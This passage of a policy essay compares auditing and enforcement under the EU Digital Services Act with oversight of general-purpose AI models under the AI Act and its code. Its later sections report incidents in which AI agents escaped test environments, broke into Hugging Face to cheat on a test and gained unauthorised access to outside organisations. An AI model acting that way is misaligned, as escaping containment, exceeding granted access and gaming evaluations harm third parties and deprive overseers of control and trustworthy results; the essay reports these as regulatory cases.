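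In either case, the auditor has looked only at videos on the company's list. Another 90,000 false videos that the company never noticed would not change the opinion. The Council of Europe also wanted auditors to examine whether a code is getting closer to its goals, but Article 37 does not provide for that.

Auditors could still be very useful in checking whether companies keep their promises, because they can see records that EDMO's reviewers could not. They can find out whether Microsoft's "cooperation with fact-checkers" was a subscription to a newswire, or whether TikTok counted fake accounts sensibly. Whether they check such things depends partly on the benchmarks the platforms give them.

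### External evaluation under the general-purpose AI code

The AI Act has no counterpart to Article 37 of the Digital Services Act. No provider of a general-purpose model has to hire an independent auditor to check each year whether it complies with the AI Act or keeps its commitments under the GPAI code. The provider's own staff may carry out the model evaluations that Article 55 of the AI Act requires. The Act provides for outside assessment of certain high-risk AI systems, but not of general-purpose models.

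The GPAI code goes somewhat further. Under its safety and security chapter, a developer must have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. There are two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, with regard to the risk in question, as a comparable model that has already gone through the full assessment.
- The developer looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

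The developer includes the evaluators' findings in the model report it sends to the AI Office. After release, the developer must also give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including versions with fewer safeguards, so they can look for problems the first tests missed. The exception for comparably safe models applies here too.

External evaluation of this kind is quite different from a DSA audit.

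| | DSA audit | External evaluation under the GPAI code |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A legal duty | A commitment in a voluntary code |
| Subject | Whether a company met its duties and kept its commitments | What a model can do and how well its safeguards work |
| Who chooses the outsider | The platform | The developer |
| Timing | Every year | Normally before a model's release, with further access afterwards |
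| Where the findings go | To the regulators and, apart from confidential parts, the public | To the AI Office; the developer publishes a summary only if reducing the risk requires it |

An outside evaluator might find that a model gives dangerous help to someone trying to make a biological weapon, which a DSA auditor would not be asked to check. But the evaluator would not normally learn whether the developer protected the model against theft, reported its last serious incident on time or followed its own rules about when to delay a release. The chapter tells developers to have someone check that their risk management is adequate and report to the board. This can be an internal audit team, with outside help only "as appropriate".

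OpenAI has products covered by both laws. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers's *Digital Services Act* (2026), so OpenAI has to pay for yearly audits of ChatGPT under the DSA. No law requires an audit of OpenAI as a developer of the models that write ChatGPT's answers. The DSA audit will deal with those models indirectly, because a search engine has to assess the systemic risks that come from its design.

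### Do weak audits count against auditing AI companies?

A sceptic could argue that the EU would be unwise to copy Article 37 of the DSA for AI. The DSA's auditors were least informative about the most important duties, and a positive opinion from a famous accounting firm may reassure people more than it should. AI is, if anything, harder to audit, and a firm that cannot tell whether a video platform endangers an election is unlikely to know whether a model could evade human control.

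The argument is strongest against a general audit of whether an AI company has made its systemic risks "acceptable". Accountants would probably treat such a vague standard as they treated Article 35, by checking that the company had a documented process. Albert worries that even a critical audit like FTI's can entrench this kind of checking.

But several of the faults come from particular rules, or the lack of them, and regulators could correct those.

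| Fault in the DSA audits | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| Auditors withhold opinions during investigations | Require an opinion based on the evidence the auditor has seen |
| A company can drop a critical auditor | Appoint auditors for several years, or let the regulator choose them |
| Readers cannot tell what auditors tested | Require auditors to publish sample sizes and methods |
| Auditors turn vague duties into paperwork checks | Publish detailed guidelines and employ specialists |
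| Auditors do not measure whether a code works | Pay for separate research; a compliance audit cannot do this |

The first three remedies are fairly simple. FTI showed that an auditor can give opinions during an investigation, so the firms are cautious by choice. An auditor's dependence on its client is also easy to reduce. A firm that earns a hypothetical €2 million a year from a platform could earn €20 million before the ten-year limit, and it risks most of that if it annoys the client in the first year. If the platform had to keep the same firm for four years, the firm could be blunter in the first three.

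The AI Office would find it harder to choose auditors than a bank regulator would. Only a few organisations can test advanced models well, and many of them rely on developers' goodwill for early access. The GPAI code's second exception is meant for cases where a developer can't find a suitable evaluator. Having a regulator choose the evaluators would make them less dependent on particular companies but would not increase their number.

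There is some evidence that detailed guidelines help. The Commission published guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and Scott and Jahangir found that most companies compared their own practices with the guidelines in their 2026 reports. The auditor FTI rejected Pornhub's reasons for not verifying ages across its whole site. Guidelines make it easier for an auditor to say that a company has not complied, but they do not make the company comply, and Pornhub still refused to verify ages.

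The specific tasks in the GPAI code's safety chapter already give auditors much of what they would need. An auditor could check whether a developer tested the model version it later released, whether outside evaluators had the access the code requires, and whether the report to the AI Office left out an unfavourable result. These are factual questions about records, much closer to Article 16(5) than to Article 35, and they matter more than a missing translation of YouTube's terms.

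Such audits would add more to public knowledge of AI than of social media. Researchers can collect posts from a platform and count how many of the false ones carry a label, even if the platform does not cooperate. They have no comparable way to learn which tests a developer ran before a release, or whether its managers overruled the staff who ran them.

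## What regulators can enforce, and what they have enforced

An auditor can find that a platform broke a promise in the disinformation code, but the European Commission cannot fine the platform for that alone. It has to show that the platform broke the DSA itself. By December 2026 the Commission had fined X and AliExpress and had made several promises by TikTok and AliExpress legally binding. As far as is publicly known, it had not reached a final decision on how any platform handles disinformation.

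### What counts as a breach

Article 73 of the DSA lets the Commission find against a very large platform on three grounds: breaking a provision of the DSA, ignoring an urgent temporary order, or breaking a binding commitment under Article 71. Breaking a code of conduct is not one of them. If signatories systematically fail to comply with a code, Article 45(4) provides only for inviting them to take "the necessary action".

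| What the platform did | Most the Commission can do about it |
|---|---|
| Broke a commitment in a code | Invite it to act, together with the Board |
| Did too little about a systemic risk (Article 35) | Fine it up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover |
| Broke a binding commitment (Article 71) | Reopen the case and fine it up to 6% |
| Gave false or incomplete answers to a formal request | Fine it up to 1% |
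| Was late in obeying certain decisions | Charge up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day |

A company under investigation can offer commitments to change its practices. If the Commission accepts them, it makes them binding and closes that part of the case, usually without deciding whether the company broke the law. If the company later breaks a commitment, the Commission can punish that breach without proving the original offence.

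Suppose a video platform called Elm promised in the disinformation code to label false videos, and then stopped. The Commission cannot fine Elm for stopping. It can open a case under Article 35 and argue that Elm now does too little about false claims in elections, but Elm may reply that its users' corrective notes work just as well as labels. To end the case, Elm might offer to label videos within 48 hours of a fact-check. Once the Commission makes that offer binding, Elm risks a fine if it stops labelling, even if the notes work well.

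### The case against X

The Commission opened its first formal DSA case on 18 December 2023, against X. It wanted to know whether X did enough about illegal content, and whether Community Notes and X's other policies effectively countered manipulation of elections and public debate. It also had narrower suspicions about X's blue checkmarks, advertisement archive and treatment of researchers.

The narrower matters moved faster. The Commission sent X its preliminary findings on them in July 2024 and imposed a fine of €120 million in December 2025, the first under the DSA. It found three breaches:

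- **Checkmarks.** Anyone could buy a blue checkmark without X meaningfully checking who they were, so the mark misled users about which accounts were genuine.
- **Advertisements.** X's public archive of ads left out important information, such as what an ad contained and who had paid for it.
- **Researchers.** X obstructed researchers who were entitled to collect public data from the platform.

The Commission took almost two years to reach its decision, although it could prove all of this without deciding how much disinformation X carried or whether Community Notes reduced it. An investigator can buy a checkmark under an invented name, or look up an ad and see that the sponsor is missing.

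In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its violations, according to BSS's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026), an AFP report. X had already renamed its "verified" users "premium". It promised to give researchers better access, including to the content of ads, and has six months to do so, subject to an outside audit. X is appealing against the fine.

The larger questions were still undecided that July, two years and seven months after the case began. In January 2026 the Commission had widened its investigation of X's recommendation system to cover a planned switch to one based on Grok, the chatbot of Musk's AI company. It also opened a separate investigation into sexualised deepfakes of women and children that Grok had produced. Widening a case is reasonable when a platform changes the system under investigation, but it also delays the decision.

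### TikTok and AliExpress

The Commission got its quickest result from TikTok. In April 2024 the company launched an app in France and Spain called TikTok Lite, which gave users points for watching and liking videos. The Commission suspected that TikTok had not assessed the risk of addiction, especially for children, before the launch. It opened a case and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them and promised never to bring the rewards programme back to the EU. The Commission made that promise binding 105 days after it opened the case.

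TikTok settled again in December 2025, on the day the Commission fined X. The Commission had provisionally found that TikTok's ad archive, like X's, was inadequate. TikTok avoided a fine by promising to show each ad in full, including its links, to update the archive within 24 hours and to disclose how advertisers had targeted people.

AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, made promises on several matters, including how it traces sellers and detects illegal products, and the Commission made them binding in June 2025. At the same time, the Commission provisionally found that AliExpress had not properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal goods on its site. It thought the company had underestimated the risk and had not properly applied its own penalties to traders who repeatedly broke the rules. The Commission has since fined AliExpress €550 million.

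That accusation matters for disinformation because it concerned Articles 34 and 35, which also cover manipulation and elections. It suggests that the Commission can build a large case on the systemic-risk duties even though they are vague. A disinformation case would be harder to prove, however. A toy with dangerous levels of lead is illegal, and a laboratory can prove what it contains. Most false posts are lawful, so the Commission would have to show that a platform's overall response to them was inadequate, without appearing to decide which opinions people may read.

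### Open cases on elections and disinformation

Besides the case against X, two investigations deal directly with the subjects of the disinformation code.

The Commission opened formal proceedings under the Digital Services Act against Facebook and Instagram on 30 April 2024, weeks before the European elections. It suspected that Meta was doing too little about deceptive advertising and disinformation, and was unlawfully reducing the visibility of political content. It also objected to the planned closure of CrowdTangle, which journalists and researchers used to follow elections as they happened.

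The other case began on 17 December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election over suspected manipulation, much of it on TikTok. The Commission is examining how TikTok managed the risks from its recommendation system and from political advertising. No final decision in either case is publicly known.

The Commission has made some progress on recommendation systems. In November 2026, EU DisinfoLab reported that the Commission had issued preliminary findings against TikTok's "For You" feed, covering both the system's design and the content it carries. A preliminary finding is only a formal accusation, and the company may reply to it, but fines eventually followed in the X and AliExpress cases.

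Elections can take place before these procedures finish. Spain voted on 29 November 2026. According to EU DisinfoLab, the fact-checkers Newtral counted almost 1,200 TikTok videos about the election, and one in five spread claims of electoral fraud. The Spanish authority responsible for the DSA lacked the powers to press platforms to act. The Commission was still revising its election guidelines. It expected to adopt them before the end of the year, according to the European Commission's *Press statement of the European Board for Digital Services* (2026). That would be too late for the Spanish election but in time for the French and Polish elections of 2027.

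### Whether leaving the code cost X anything

None of these decisions is known to have relied on the disinformation code. This is partly because the code had no formal status under the DSA until July 2025, and the Commission had opened all these cases by then. The code also does not cover marketplaces or rewards for watching videos, and the Commission could judge ad archives and access for researchers under the DSA's own rules.

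The code could still matter in the open cases. If the Commission concludes that Meta did too little about disinformation in 2024, it might compare Meta's conduct with the code's commitments at the time. But that conduct predates the code's recognition under the Digital Services Act, and Meta could reply that the code was then purely voluntary.

X left the code in May 2023. Less than seven months later, after a vice-president of the Commission had promised it urgent scrutiny, it became the target of the first DSA case. Either of two other developments would have been reason enough to investigate, though the sequence looks like punishment. X had dismissed many of its moderators, and in October 2023 the Commission had sent it a formal request for information because of illegal and misleading posts about the Hamas attack on Israel.

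Staying in the code evidently did not protect TikTok or Meta from the accusations that led to X's fine. TikTok faced an accusation about its ad archive, and in October 2025 the Commission provisionally found that both platforms were making it too hard for researchers to get public data. X could not have used membership as a defence either, since a platform can belong to the code and still sell misleading checkmarks.

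So none of the €120 million fine can be traced to X leaving the code. Leaving may have drawn more attention to X, and it meant X could no longer cite the code in its favour in the part of the case about Community Notes. That part is unresolved, so losing this defence has not yet harmed X. The Commission also had a chance to bring X back, because the action plan that Article 75 of the DSA requires after a breach may include joining a code. AFP's account of X's plan mentions no such promise, and the plan dealt with ads and researchers rather than disinformation.

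### Staffing and pressure from Washington

The Commission's critics attribute its pace mainly to a shortage of investigators and fear of the United States.

In November 2026, EU DisinfoLab described the Commission's enforcement of the DSA as understaffed. Money should not be the main obstacle, because the DSA lets the Commission charge very large platforms a yearly fee to cover the cost of supervising them. The fee is capped at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a company with a profit of €10 billion pays at most €5 million, and a company that makes a loss pays nothing. But the Commission still has to recruit specialists who could earn far more at the companies they would be investigating. For X alone, it has to handle legal questions about the appeal, the action plan and the unfinished investigation.

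The US government has put pressure on the EU. President Donald Trump called the fine on X censorship, and a few weeks later the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had warned Twitter that it could not hide. The US trade representative threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions. The US government has also announced it will join X's attempt to overturn the fine in court, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

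The Commission replies that the DSA has nothing to do with censorship, that it applies the same rules to companies from every country, and that the EU has a sovereign right to regulate its own market. The reply is convincing on the fine, because X can follow the rules on checkmarks, ads and researchers without removing any posts. It is less convincing as an answer to American worries about the open part of the case, where the Commission may have to decide whether X does enough about lawful falsehoods.

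The evidence on whether the pressure has worked is mixed. The Commission opened the Grok investigation about a month after the sanctions, which suggests they had not frightened it off. But it fined AliExpress, a Chinese company, more than four times as much as X, an American one, and the most politically sensitive part of the X case remains unfinished. Both facts could have other explanations. AliExpress faced a different accusation, and the law requires the Commission to set fines by the gravity and duration of the breach. The unfinished part of the X case involves judging Community Notes, which is harder than checking an ad archive. Two fines are too few to separate political caution from legal difficulty, and I expect both played some part.

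### What the AI Office can do

The AI Act gives the Commission, acting through the AI Office, four main powers over providers of general-purpose models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets them out by article:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | To request documents and information |
| 92 | To evaluate a model and demand access to it |
| 93 | To request that a provider meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
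| 101 | To impose fines |

The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, allows the Commission to ask for a model's source code and its weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that largely determine what it does. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the company's own staff have. It can require the company to switch off logs of what the evaluators do, because a developer could use them to see which questions the Commission was asking and adjust the model to answer them well.

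The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. When judging their independence, it must consider whether they had a contract with the provider or another provider in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible, but it may rule out some of the most experienced evaluators, who often work for the developers.

If a model poses an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can order temporary measures, such as keeping the model off the EU market, before it opens formal proceedings. Ordinary cases are slower, and a provider has at least 21 days to reply to preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine.

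Under Article 93(3) of the AI Act, the Commission can also make commitments binding when a provider of a model with systemic risk offers, during talks with the AI Office, to reduce that risk. Commitments in the GPAI code are not binding in this way, but they can affect the size of a fine. Article 101 requires the Commission to take them into account, without specifying whether they should raise or lower the fine. The Commission's guidelines count kept commitments in a company's favour. A company that signed up to outside testing and secretly skipped it could hardly expect the same treatment, and having signed, it would find it difficult to claim that it had not known what was expected.

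### One company under both laws

A hypothetical company, Juniper, runs a very large video platform, develops an advanced AI model and has a worldwide turnover of €40 billion a year.

| Breach | Maximum under the DSA | Maximum under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to reduce a systemic risk | €2.4 billion (6%) | €1.2 billion (3%) |
| Giving the Commission misleading information | €400 million (1%) | €1.2 billion (3%) |

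The DSA has the higher maximum fine for serious failures, but the AI Act's maximum fine for misleading the regulator is three times the DSA's. Juniper therefore has more reason to answer the AI Office's questions carefully than it would seem from the maximum fines for serious failures alone.

The AI Act can be harsher on a small company for every type of failure, because its limit is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €100 million would face a fine of at most €6 million under the DSA and €15 million under the AI Act. The limits for serious failures are equal at a turnover of €250 million.

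Actual fines may be far below these limits. A fine of €120 million, like X's, would be 5% of Juniper's maximum fine under the DSA and about a day's turnover. An order to withdraw its model from the EU would probably cost a company like Juniper much more than that.

### The AI Office's first four months

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. It asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send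 a further request, and a company that ignores that one risks a fine.

At first the AI Office left out some developers with which it was already in close contact. That changed after a series of incidents in which AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environments. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July two OpenAI models used a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

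Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the Commission as investigating both companies. The Commission asked them for more details in November.

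In September, Cornelißen reports, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Commission says that on 9 October it called a special meeting of its panel of independent scientists to discuss loss of control over models. Mätzler notes that the AI Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser.

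As far as is publicly known, by early December it had not fined a provider or ordered one to restrict a model. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called the requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

The AI Office is small for its job. According to Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told the European Parliament before the new powers began that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Stan put the unit that would use the powers at 36 people, about one for each company that received questions in August. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, so it may be better prepared to test a model than to fight a long court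 case.

### Models that escape during testing

The escapes have exposed a possible gap in the law. Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the Act did not apply because their agents were being tested.

The Commission told Soares that the duties on systemic risk apply from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. That makes practical sense, because a model can break into a company's computers before it goes on sale. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, is less certain. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market, and that there is no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

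The companies' argument has weaknesses. The exemption covers only models that are not yet on the market, so it would not cover a model that customers were already using. It also excludes "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agent reached Hugging Face's live systems, although the phrase seems to refer to planned trials, and nobody planned for the agent to reach those systems.

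Even if the Commission wins that argument, some of its remedies would be of little use, such as withdrawing a model that was never on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could also say it had shut a model down and moved to another. He suggests checking whether companies keep their commitments under the GPAI code, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to report serious incidents and reassess their risks afterwards.

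The GPAI code may prove more useful to a regulator than the disinformation code has been, because it can turn a general duty in the AI Act into a specific deadline. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but companies could dispute what that means. The code's safety chapter gives a signatory five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach. If the report arrives on day 30, the Commission still has to prove that the company violated the Act, but it can point to a deadline the company accepted.

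According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May 2026, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public software library. The reporting duty had applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026, so it might have to show that the failure continued after that date.

### Will enforcement be slow and procedural?

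The DSA's record suggests that the AI Office will take years to impose its first fine. The Commission fined X 27 months after X's duties under the DSA began, and at the same pace the first fine under the AI Act would come in November 2028. The Commission punished the breaches that were easiest to prove, and its earliest moves on AI have been questions about documents and incidents. This suggests that the first fine will be for something like a late report rather than a dangerous model.

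Slow enforcement would do more damage in AI than in social media. Facebook in 2026 is still recognisably the service the Commission began investigating in 2024. But if a developer replaces its main model every four months, a two-year case will end six models later, and an order to fix the original model will be useless.

The Commission has also acted against TikTok and AliExpress. It got TikTok Lite's rewards withdrawn in 105 days, because it could threaten to suspend a new product that TikTok could easily do without. It fined AliExpress more than X, in a case about managing a systemic risk. Disinformation cases have probably been slow partly because they involve lawful speech. Few people will argue that the law protects an AI agent breaking into Hugging Face, so the AI Office should face less of that difficulty.

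The AI Office also began with some advantages. It had spent a year in contact with the companies before its powers took effect, and some of the duties it enforces are more clearly defined than those in Article 35 of the DSA. The companies may be less inclined to fight, too. Soares reports that in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all supported slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. It would be awkward for them to insist a month later that regulators had no right to ask how they contain their models. They may still do so, since supporting a general slowdown is easier than accepting a fine.

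The AI Office may still have trouble enforcing the rules. Nobody has tested its powers in court, the dispute over the research exemption could take years to settle, and measuring how dangerous a model is may be harder than finding illegal toys. The US government backed X over a €120 million fine, and it has more at stake in its leading AI companies than in X.

The prediction about procedure looks sounder than the one about speed. The first penalty under the AI Act will probably be for a missing report, an incomplete answer or a refusal of access, because those breaches are the easiest to prove and the Act punishes them as heavily as any other. Such a penalty would still matter. A regulator that learns of an escape five days later can ask for the model's logs and have the fault repaired before the next test. If it learns of the escape from a newspaper months later, the company may already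 have retired the model.
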